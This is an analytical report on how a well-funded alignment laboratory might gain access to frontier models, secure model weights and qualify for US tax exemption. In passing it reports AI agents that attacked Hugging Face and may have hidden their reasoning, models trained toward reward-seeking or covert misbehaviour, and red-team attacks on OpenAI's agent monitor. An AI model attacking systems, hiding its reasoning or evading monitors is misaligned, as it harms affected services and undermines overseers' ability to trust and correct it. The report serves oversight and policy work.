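| Internal activations | Record the numbers the model calculates as it works | Check whether a model recognises a test without writing so |
| Checkpoints | Run copies from earlier in training | Find when a bad habit first appeared |
| Full weights on company premises | Alter any part of the model | Remove the internal pattern for "this is a test" and see whether behaviour gets worse |
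| Training data and decisions | Search the data, read the graders' instructions and question the staff who wrote them | Trace a bad habit to the documents or rewards that taught it |

Researchers may also want a company to repeat part of its training with one thing changed. This would require the company's chips and engineers as well as its permission.

### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

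Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, studying the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. They and OpenAI agreed in advance on seven questions, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and repairs worked. An alignment laboratory would care most about how the behaviour arose, because a lasting remedy would probably have to change the training.

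OpenAI first selected and provided about 285 transcripts of the agents' work. When the investigators pointed out gaps, it invited them back and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. The result suggested that the agents whose transcripts they had had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages.

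METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the team used about $400,000 of free model credits and could not have done the work without them. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, one person working full time would need about a century to read them all. The team therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, itself an OpenAI model, to do most of the reading of transcripts from OpenAI's agents. The model made errors that the team took some time to notice.

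The investigators saw raw reasoning that customers do not see, but they could not send messages to the main model in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models and automated searches of the training data. OpenAI provided nearly complete transcripts and conversations with nine researchers, but it did not provide the ability to run the models or automated searches of the training data.

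OpenAI could cut any non-public information from the public report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say they noted every important cut. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI published its own technical report the same week, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators had not seen it beforehand and had no remit to check it.

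### METR inside Anthropic

METR spent longer at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In that time METR's staff did the work of two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR again took no payment but accepted free tokens.

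METR published its conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but little of the supporting evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

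Even so, the public learned more because of METR's access. Anthropic had publicly reported in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and that the company considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models posed little risk of catastrophe but said that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

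Anthropic also continued to work with METR after METR criticized it publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions, while *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that it could still require redactions. The November assessment shows how Anthropic can require redactions without having a veto over the conclusions.

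Companies have cut much less from other METR reports. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says none had editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, METR left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist OpenAI had answered. Lucas Sato of METR said these cuts did not affect the conclusions.

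The difference is probably due to the subject of each assessment. Evidence that a model cheats may embarrass its developer, but showing why training is going faster would help the developer's rivals. A laboratory that found a safer way to train a company's models would often need to publish details of that training, so it should expect treatment closer to the November assessment than to the earlier ones.

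### Joint research and government testing

Apollo Research has co-authored research with OpenAI. In 2025, OpenAI trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert misbehaviour, and Apollo tested the resulting models. In 2026, OpenAI let Apollo study checkpoints of o3 from a training run in which reward-seeking increased. Joint projects have given outsiders more access to training than audits usually do, but they only happen if OpenAI wants them, and a company that co-writes a paper has a say in the paper's conclusions.

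The UK AI Security Institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had given the institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, a model with some of its usual refusals removed, and the raw reasoning of the model that monitors users for biological misuse. That December, Google DeepMind signed a wider agreement that covers shared models, shared data and joint publications. A private laboratory could not match the institute's access to the government's national security experts, but the institute might hire or work with such a laboratory, as it already does with METR.

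Outside researchers can also learn useful things without using a model. OpenAI's written answers to the GPT-5 checklist made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

### Why companies hold back

The reason companies give most openly for limiting access is to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some details, such as those about compute and training, are commercially sensitive and others could help malicious actors. A model's raw reasoning is also valuable because a rival could train another model on it.

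Every outside group with access gives thieves another target. Attackers stole a METR key for public models in March 2026 and probed METR's systems in May, although METR (2026) believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models only by codenames (METR, 2026). Companies may ask a large laboratory for much stronger protection.

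Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because an outsider's report could become evidence in a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, and internal records may contain information about customers or other companies. Wijk and colleagues left out some search terms because the terms named third-party services that nobody had publicly linked to the attack.

Staff time may be the hardest limit to remove. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke in some depth to three visitors during what the visitors called an unusually busy period. At that ratio, a laboratory that sent 30 people would need time from 90 OpenAI researchers. OpenAI also said it could not reconstruct the exact timing of each agent's actions with the time and compute it had.

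Companies keep some models from almost everyone. Anthropic's August risk report described an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic may have built Model 2 for specialised internal work, thought it too dangerous to release, or feared it would speed up others. If some dangers appear only in the most capable models, they would appear first in models like this one, which customers cannot use.

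### What governments can compel or block

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. A nonprofit appointed this way could gain access that a company had refused, but it would be answering the Commission's questions under confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets. METR already gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, so it is unclear how much the Commission could learn about a model like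 Model 2.

Independent researchers may gain more from the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their riskiest models on the market, including the models' reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. These promises correspond to the first two levels in the table above. They do not cover fine-tuning, checkpoints, weights or training data, and each company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators.

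American rules do less for outside researchers than the European code does. A METR guide summarises the code and the laws in California, New York and Illinois. California requires large developers to publish how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to involve any. Companies that signed the September 2026 White House accord pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors, but they could keep that pledge while giving far less access than METR has at Anthropic.

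Governments can also restrict access. Resolution warns that a company may be unable to share a model if others also have a say in who gets access. A rule that limited a dangerous model to people in the United States would exclude Resolution's researchers in London and Melbourne.

### Whether money buys access

There is little evidence that companies sell deep access. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, but in November it could not publish most of its best evidence. Even a large laboratory would also be a minor customer. Spending $100 million a year on Anthropic's models would equal about 0.15% of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

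Money would help most by paying for more staff. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too small, too close socially to Anthropic's employees and too easy to remove to act as a check on the company. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to little more than half a year of one person's work. A laboratory that kept ten researchers at each of four companies all year would do about 70 times as much work, if the companies could spare the staff to help them.

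A laboratory with $200 million a year could also buy its own model credits instead of relying on gifts from the companies it was studying. At the rate of the Hugging Face investigation, a team working 250 days a year would use about $17 million of credits.

Respected staff may matter more than either. Companies have reason to invite researchers who find problems the companies have missed. METR and Redwood researchers found such problems during three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

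Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, so a laboratory endowed with Anthropic shares would not qualify to evaluate Anthropic until it sold them. If a laboratory trained its own frontier models, companies would see it as a competitor and have good reason to keep their training methods from it. A donor therefore cannot assume that one organisation could both train frontier models and study those of other companies.

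A laboratory with billions in funding would probably get longer stays at companies, more joint projects and more frequent use of unreleased models than today's groups, and it might get checkpoints for particular studies. It is much less likely to get a standing right to inspect training data or to have a company repeat its training runs, because the company would have to give up secrets and compute that a grant cannot easily replace. Donors with influence over a company could change this. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's co-founders still run their company, so either could press for an access agreement alongside a gift. The laboratory would then depend on the same donor for both funding and model access.

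### Terms to ask for

Most current access depends on the companies' goodwill. A contract could make it more dependable, and a laboratory would have the most bargaining power before it announced the partnership. The periods in the table are suggestions.

| Term | What the contract would say | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The company has 30 days to request cuts, and only to protect security, personal data or listed trade secrets | OpenAI and Anthropic could cut any non-public information |
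| Disputed cuts | An expert whom both sides accept reads the passage and decides within two weeks | The company judges its own redactions |
| Disclosure | Each report describes what is missing and whether the conclusions depend on it | Readers cannot otherwise tell how much the company removed |
| Delayed release | Trade secrets cut from a report become public after 18 months unless the expert extends the delay | Other researchers cannot check the findings |
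| Choice of data | The laboratory can sample records itself and add questions as it learns more | OpenAI selected the first transcripts and set the dates |
| Preservation | The company keeps agreed models and checkpoints, under guard if necessary, until the study ends | Investigators could not run the main model in the Hugging Face attack |
| Notice | The company gives six months' notice before ending access and lets current studies finish | A company can remove its critics at once |

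The right to disclose redactions should be easy to obtain, since METR already has it. Getting companies to accept an outside judge of redactions would be harder, but Anthropic has accepted part of the idea. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report, so METR could see what the public version left out. Companies would probably resist delayed release most, although training details lose much of their commercial value as methods improve.

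No contract can make a company cooperate willingly, so the laboratory would also need agreements with several. If each of three companies had an independent 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be 0.8%. The real risk would be higher, because a new law or a damaging leak could affect all three at once. Having several partners would also let researchers test whether a finding from one company's model held for another's. But each company would insist that the laboratory keep its secrets from the others, so the laboratory would have to separate its teams. That would limit the constant conversation between researchers that Resolution's founders consider the main advantage of a large organisation.

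## What it takes to protect frontier model weights

Companies are unlikely to lend their model weights to a laboratory that cannot protect them, and a laboratory that trained its own frontier model would have to protect those weights too.

### What a thief gains

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the company's filters or account bans. As with open weights, the thief can also train away the model's refusals. *AI Security Priorities (2026)* warns that the thief could then distribute the unrestricted model widely.

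Running the copy would be cheap. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and would fit on one server with eight B300 chips. At list prices, that server rents for about $75 an hour.

A stolen model is equally useful whoever trained it, so a nonprofit would attract the same attackers as OpenAI or Anthropic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) plans for state operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion, which equals the smallest gift considered here. An additional attack may cost a state far less, because the state already has tools and access from earlier operations.

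The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is weak evidence that weights are safe. Experts interviewed for RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) said that most attacks by the best-equipped states never become public. Leading models have also leaked, including Meta's first Llama model, which appeared online in 2023 after the company shared it with approved researchers.

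Rivals can also copy much of a model's ability by training on its answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing this, and in a September 2026 advisory the NSA, CISA and FBI accused MiniMax and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens this way. A laboratory that sold no access to its model would avoid most of this risk.

### RAND's five levels

RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. It then set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Every level includes the protections of the levels below it.

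| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multi-factor login, regular software updates, a reputable data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded buildings, security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal staff | Access only through software that makes copying hard, constant monitoring, two independent layers of defence |
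| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Encryption does little good if an employee with the key copies the weights, and SL2 does not cover disloyal staff.

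The limit on outgoing data works because text takes up far less space than weights. A connection that carries 10,000 bytes a second can deliver about 2,500 tokens a second, enough for dozens of researchers to read the model's replies as it writes them. Copying two terabytes through the same connection would take more than six years. But RAND's experts disagreed about such limits. Some thought them very effective and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would seriously hamper legitimate work.

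The experts disagreed even more about defending against the most capable attackers. Some believed SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and expected it to require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about facilities that only run finished models. It says developers could build such facilities now with proven technology. They would have fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on who could enter, but they would not solve how to train a model securely.

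Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft standard covers the measures that need years of preparation, such as construction and persuading chipmakers to redesign hardware. A laboratory whose donors could not sell their shares until 2027 would have to start designing its buildings almost at once to meet that timetable.

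### The level that leading companies meet

OpenAI and Anthropic are at or slightly below SL3, according to a December 2026 Financial Times report described in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). Anthropic disputes the assessments and says RAND made them without access to its internal systems.

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report classed sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine previously unknown software flaws as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. The company also acknowledged that no frontier developer could reliably stop such attackers.

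Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard covers a similar range of attackers to RAND's SL3. A passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* lists criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use untargeted techniques. Anthropic's newer policy recommends SL4 for the industry, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company now argues that some safety commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

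Progress has been slow even for well-funded companies. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If that estimate and the December assessments are both right, the two leading companies have advanced at most one level in a year and a half.

SL3 is therefore a reasonable minimum for a laboratory that holds frontier weights. It would leave the laboratory exposed to state hackers, but no more than the companies are. A laboratory that borrowed a company's model and guarded it less well than the company does would make the model easier to steal, since thieves need only one copy.

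### An estimate of the cost

No developer appears to have published what it costs to reach any of these levels. The largest available figure comes from Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study and says in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres for the United States would require "tens of billions" of dollars. That total is more than the largest gift considered here, but it covers entire facilities, so the extra cost of securing them would be lower.

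The table gives a rough estimate for a laboratory that already has good ordinary security and owns the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier, which costs about $234 million a year.

| Estimated extra cost per year | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $25–50 million | $75–150 million |
| Outside testing, tools and vetting | $5–15 million | $20–50 million |
| Securing the chips and their building | $12–23 million | $47–117 million |
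| Total | $42–88 million | $142–317 million |

Each employee costs $1 million a year, as in the earlier budgets. Keeping one post staffed day and night takes about five people. The lower staff figure for SL3 covers three such posts and ten specialists, and the one for SL4 covers ten posts and 25 specialists. The upper figures are twice as high. Securing the chips adds 5–10% to the cost of the cluster at SL3 and 20–50% at SL4. These percentages and the testing costs are assumptions, so the totals show only the likely scale.

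Staff and testing costs depend little on the size of the cluster, so they take up a larger share of a small organisation's budget. At SL3 they come to $30–65 million a year. That is 15–33% of the $200 million budget assumed for a laboratory that works on companies' models, but at most 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

The cost of securing chips grows with the size of the cluster, so a frontier laboratory would save most by limiting how many chips can access its best model. SL4 would cost about $235–550 million a year if the laboratory secured only the $700 million of compute used for the final training runs, and $800 million to $2 billion if it secured all $3.5 billion of its first-year compute.

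Responding to a suspected break-in also costs money, because the laboratory may have to stop training while it investigates. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that this makes containment decisions harder. Each idle day on the 36,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would waste about $3.5 million.

### How security gets in the way of research

Strict security would interfere with alignment research more than with most uses of a model, because the researchers need to look inside the model and change it. The draft SL5 standard confines fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals to "weight enclaves", isolated areas that run only approved software. Researchers could not write and run code there interactively, because each program would first have to pass testing and receive a digital signature. An experiment that needed 20 corrections might take an afternoon on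 an ordinary computer, but four weeks if each new version waited one working day for approval.

The limit on outgoing data would be another obstacle. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 activations per token, stored at two bytes each. Recording all of them takes two megabytes per token. A thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each would produce two terabytes of activations, as much data as the weights. Researchers would have to analyse the data inside the enclave and take out only small summaries.

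Alignment researchers want to keep many checkpoints, which adds to the risk of theft and conflicts with security teams' aim of keeping as few copies as possible. If a laboratory saved 154 checkpoints of a frontier model, as EleutherAI did for each Pythia model, the later ones would be almost as valuable to a thief as the finished model.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have authorised access to the weights. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest of five clearance levels would need an escort in secure areas, and two authorised people would always have to be present. A visiting professor could still take part, but only with a cleared colleague alongside and a log of everything the professor did.

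Thiergart says that US government clearances take too long for AI companies, and that separating staff into groups that cannot share information would reduce productivity too much. Many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, so a citizenship rule would exclude many of the people a laboratory most needs. At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting investors and others with influence, which for a nonprofit would presumably mean its donors and trustees.

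Researchers would also lose some of their usual tools. SL5 allows outside software only from extremely reliable suppliers, and *Implications of the AI Security Gap* suggests that a list of the programs used at a frontier company would probably be longer than the article itself.

Rented computers are harder to secure because the provider controls the building and employs its staff. Confidential computing reduces the risk by keeping data encrypted outside the chip and restricting what the host computer can read. But Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on the host's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. A laboratory could reach SL3 with a carefully chosen provider, but it could not move a frontier model between whichever providers had the cheapest spare chips.

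Publishing research becomes riskier too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some valuable training methods. The laboratory would therefore need to check its papers for such methods before publication. The check could delay a safety remedy that other developers needed, especially if the remedy also made models more capable.

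### Keeping the weights somewhere else

The cheapest solution is to leave a company's weights where they are. Researchers would work in the company's offices or send approved experiments to its computers, and the company would continue to pay for the security it already needs. The laboratory would still have to vet its staff and protect its notes and results. It would also depend on the company for access, which makes the contract terms described earlier more important.

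A government could host the weights instead. Nevo proposes data centres that the US government would own and run with private partners, much as it runs its national laboratories. Small pilot sites would come first and run models without pretraining them. A nonprofit could use such a site to test a finished model's behaviour, but the site would be a poor place to study the model's internals, because its software would be fixed and researchers doing that work constantly write new code.

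If the laboratory had to hold the weights itself, it could keep its best model offline, whereas a company must keep its models connected to the internet to serve millions of customers. The laboratory could also delete checkpoints once a study ended, or share security staff between teams, as Resolution hopes to do.

A laboratory that used only published weights would avoid most of these costs, because anyone can already download those weights. It would need stronger protection only if its own training made the model substantially more capable or dangerous.

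### Legal duties

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. The frontier run priced earlier uses about five times that amount in pretraining alone. Nonprofits are not exempt, but some of the law's duties depend on revenue.

| Duty under SB 53 | Any developer above the compute threshold | Only those with revenue above $500 million |
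|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information when releasing a new frontier model | Yes | Must add summaries of its risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes, usually within 15 days | Same |
| Avoid retaliating against staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Must also provide an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish and follow a safety framework that covers weight security | No | Yes |
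| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |

A laboratory without large revenue could therefore train a frontier model without publishing any plan to protect its weights. It would have to report a theft only if the theft led to death or injury. If it never released the model, it would also have no release information to publish.

A nonprofit could exceed the revenue threshold in two ways. The law counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning organisations under common control, so OpenAI's revenue would count if the OpenAI Foundation created a laboratory and kept control of it. Donations might also count as revenue, so a laboratory that received more than $500 million of them in one year would need legal advice.

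The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and no minimum revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold poses "systemic risk". The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, even free of charge or with published weights. For a nonprofit with little turnover, the maximum fine would be €15 million.

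The Act does not cover models that a laboratory develops and uses solely for scientific research, so a laboratory that kept its model in-house would probably be exempt from these duties. Adapting an open model is also unlikely to trigger them. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that modifies another developer's model generally becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute.

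## What US tax-exempt law allows

US tax law would let a charity train frontier models, study other companies' models and pay its researchers millions of dollars. The strictest rules concern whom the laboratory serves and how it deals with its donors.

### The tests for exemption

US research charities are usually exempt from income tax under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code, and donors can deduct gifts to them. To qualify, a laboratory must pass two tests in the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019). First, its charter must limit it to purposes such as science, education or charity, and must commit its assets to such purposes even if it closes. State attorneys general enforce that commitment, which is why two of them reviewed OpenAI's change of structure. Second, the laboratory must spend all but an "insubstantial" part of its effort on those purposes.

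An alignment laboratory would most naturally claim a scientific purpose. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* summarizes the rule as requiring that the work be scientific, be research, and be in the public interest. Research meets the last condition if the laboratory offers its results to everyone on equal terms, does the work for a US government body, or otherwise aims to benefit the public, for example by publishing. The research may also benefit an industry. In *Rev. Rul. 71-506* (1971), the IRS accepted an engineering society that studied heating and air conditioning, a subject useful to manufacturers.

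Two rules limit who else may gain from a charity. "Private inurement" means passing a charity's earnings to insiders such as founders or trustees. The law forbids any amount of it, though insiders may receive reasonable pay. "Private benefit" also covers gains by outsiders, and is lawful only if it is incidental to the public good. The regulation gives the example of a museum that exhibits local artists' work, sells it and gives them 90% of the price. The museum fails the test because the artists' gain is much more than a side effect.

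In another example, a school teaches a programme that belongs to its president's company. The school pays the company royalties, uses its trainers, and must hand over any new course material if the licence ends. It does not qualify for tax exemption, even if the royalties are fair. A laboratory founded by Anthropic executives would be in a similar position if it studied only Claude, under a contract that passed every improvement back to Anthropic. Studying several companies' models and giving all of the companies the same findings at the same time would be much safer.

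Secrecy can also endanger the exemption. In *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976), the IRS ruled that company-funded research was in the public interest if the researchers published it promptly, but not if they withheld it for longer than they needed to secure patent rights. The 18-month delay suggested earlier for trade secrets might fail that test if it covered most of a laboratory's findings, but would probably do no harm if it covered a few details in otherwise complete papers.

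Testing models for paying companies puts tax exemption at greater risk. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS refused exemption to an organisation that mainly tested drugs for pharmaceutical companies, because such tests are an ordinary part of bringing a product to market. METR avoids this problem by refusing payment from companies for testing their models. "Testing for public safety" is an exempt purpose, but donors cannot deduct gifts to an organisation that has no other exempt purpose.

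Charities may not take part in election campaigns. They may lobby for or against laws, but not as a substantial part of their work. A public charity can instead choose a spending limit that rises with its budget, up to $1 million a year. For a laboratory that spends $200 million a year, the maximum is 0.5% of its spending. Private foundations pay a tax on lobbying that in practice rules it out, though they may publish nonpartisan research and answer a legislature's written request for advice. A donor who wants to fund more lobbying can give to a social welfare organisation under section 501(c)(4), but cannot deduct the gift.

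### Selling access to a model

A laboratory that trained its own model might want to sell access to it. Letting academics use the model serves the exempt purpose, even if they pay a fee. *Rev. Rul. 69-526* (1969) concerned medical researchers who charged patients less than the cost of their care, and the IRS accepted them as a scientific organisation.

Selling a service to businesses at market prices would be an unrelated business, and the laboratory would pay the 21% corporate tax on the profit. If it earned $50 million from these sales and spent $30 million providing the service, it would owe $4.2 million, even if it spent the profit on safety research.

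The law exempts some research income from this tax. Any charity can do untaxed research for federal or state governments, and universities and hospitals can do it for anyone. An organisation that mainly does fundamental research can too, if it makes the results freely available to the public. A laboratory that published everything might qualify, and a company could then pay it for a study without the income being taxed. But selling model access is a service, which none of these exceptions covers. Royalties are generally untaxed, so the laboratory could license its weights to a cloud company for a share of the sales, as long as it left serving customers to that company.

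The laboratory could lose its tax exemption if its sales grew too large. In *American Institute for Economic Research v. United States* (1962), the U.S. Court of Claims ruled against a research institute because selling two of its publications was "a pure business activity carried on for gain". Charities usually avoid this risk by moving sales into a subsidiary that pays tax on its profits and sends the rest to the charity as dividends.

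### Four ways to give $3 billion

Suppose an Anthropic founder wants to give $3 billion of listed stock, about 36 million shares at the offer price. The founder paid almost nothing for them and has held them for years.

The founder could set up a private foundation that makes grants to the laboratory. The laboratory could itself be a private operating foundation, which does its own research instead of funding other people's, or a public charity, which needs support from many sources. The founder could also put the shares in a donor-advised fund and recommend grants from there.

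| | Private foundation | Private operating foundation | Public charity | Donor-advised fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most the donor can deduct each year for shares | 20% of income | 30% of income | 30% of income | 30% of income |
| Minimum annual spending | $150 million | About $100 million, on its own research | None | None |
| Public support test | No | No | One-third of support | The fund's sponsor already passes |
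| Buying from or lending to the donor | Banned, even at a fair price | Banned, even at a fair price | Allowed at a fair price | The fund may pay the donor nothing |
| Tax on investment income | 1.39% | 1.39% | None | None |
| Limit on shares in one company | Yes | Yes | Usually none | Yes |

Few donors have enough income for the deduction limits to make much difference. Donors can carry unused deductions forward for five years after the year of the gift. A founder with a steady income of $300 million a year, slightly more than each founder's sales at the listing, could deduct $60 million a year for a gift to a private foundation, or $360 million over the six years. The other three paths would allow $540 million, which is still only 18% of the gift. To deduct the full $3 billion through one of those three, the founder would need $10 billion of income over the six years. A rule that took effect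 in 2026 also excludes gifts worth up to 0.5% of a donor's income.

The larger saving is on capital gains. If the founder sold the shares before donating the proceeds, they would owe 23.8% in federal tax, or about $714 million. A public charity can sell donated shares without paying tax, while a private foundation would pay about $42 million.

A founder who gives shares to an ordinary private foundation may also have to wait until the lock-up ends to deduct their full market value. The full deduction requires that the shares have a readily available market price, and shares that are still locked up may not meet that condition. If they don't, the deduction is limited to what the founder paid for them.

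The $150 million minimum for a private foundation is 5% of its investments. Grants, its own research and reasonable running costs count towards it. An operating foundation must spend at least 85% of its income or 85% of the $150 million, whichever is lower, on its own work. An endowed laboratory would usually also have to spend 3⅓% of its investments, which is the $100 million in the table. Anthropic's shares pay no dividends, so the $100 million would normally be the higher requirement, and a laboratory with a $200 million budget would easily meet both.

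Public charity status is harder to get with one dominant donor. Over five years, at least a third of the laboratory's support must come from the public, and each private donor counts only up to 2% of the total. Money from US government bodies and from other publicly supported charities generally counts in full. If X is the amount, in billions of dollars, that the laboratory raises from those sources and from small donors, it passes when

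X + 0.02 × (3 + X) ≥ (3 + X) ÷ 3,

which requires about $1.37 billion on top of the founder's $3 billion. Six more founders who gave $3 billion each would not help much. The seven would count for only 14% of the total, because it takes 17 donors at 2% each to reach a third.

A laboratory that actively seeks public funding can sometimes qualify with only 10% public support. It would then need about $260 million from other sources. Grants from donor-advised funds may help because they come from a public charity and normally count in full. But the IRS said in 2017 that it was considering treating them as gifts from the original donors, so relying on them would be risky.

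Some legal forms avoid the test. A university is automatically a public charity, so the laboratory could be one of its institutes. A separate "supporting organisation" can also qualify if it exists to help a university or another public charity and the donor does not control it.

The ban on deals with donors could affect which models a laboratory can use. Private foundations may not buy from, rent from or lend to their "disqualified persons". These include major donors, the foundation's managers, their close families, and any company in which such people together hold more than 35% of the votes. A company also counts as a major donor if it has given more than 2% of everything the foundation has ever received. If Anthropic gave that much, a laboratory set up as a private foundation could no longer buy Claude credits from it.

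One founder's gift would not cause this problem, because each founder has about 8% of Anthropic's ordinary votes, counting a seventh of the special share that the founders hold together. If five founders gave to the same foundation, they would together have about 39%, and the foundation would probably break the rule by buying from Anthropic. Anthropic could still provide model access for free.

### What the founders' votes mean for a foundation

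*Internal Revenue Code § 4943* also limits how much of a company a private foundation may own, even if the foundation never deals with the company. The foundation may normally hold up to 20% of the voting stock, minus whatever its disqualified persons hold. If they hold 9%, the foundation may hold 11%. If they hold more than 20%, it may not keep even non-voting shares. A private foundation could not normally keep a stake as large as the OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI, but most public charities could.

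Calculating voting stock is unusual for Anthropic because the founders' joint company, the Founder LLC, holds one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but an independent trust elects a majority of the directors. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a holder's voting stock normally depends on its power to elect directors. The IRS used that measure in a 2017 ruling, which Ezel summarises in *Private Letter Ruling 201737003*.

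Before the listing, the trust chose four of seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026). If that is still the split, the special share accounts for

3/7 × 50.1% ≈ 21.5%

of the voting stock. The founders' ordinary shares add at least two points, which brings the total to about 24%. A foundation that counted all seven founders as disqualified persons would therefore be over the limit before it owned a single share.

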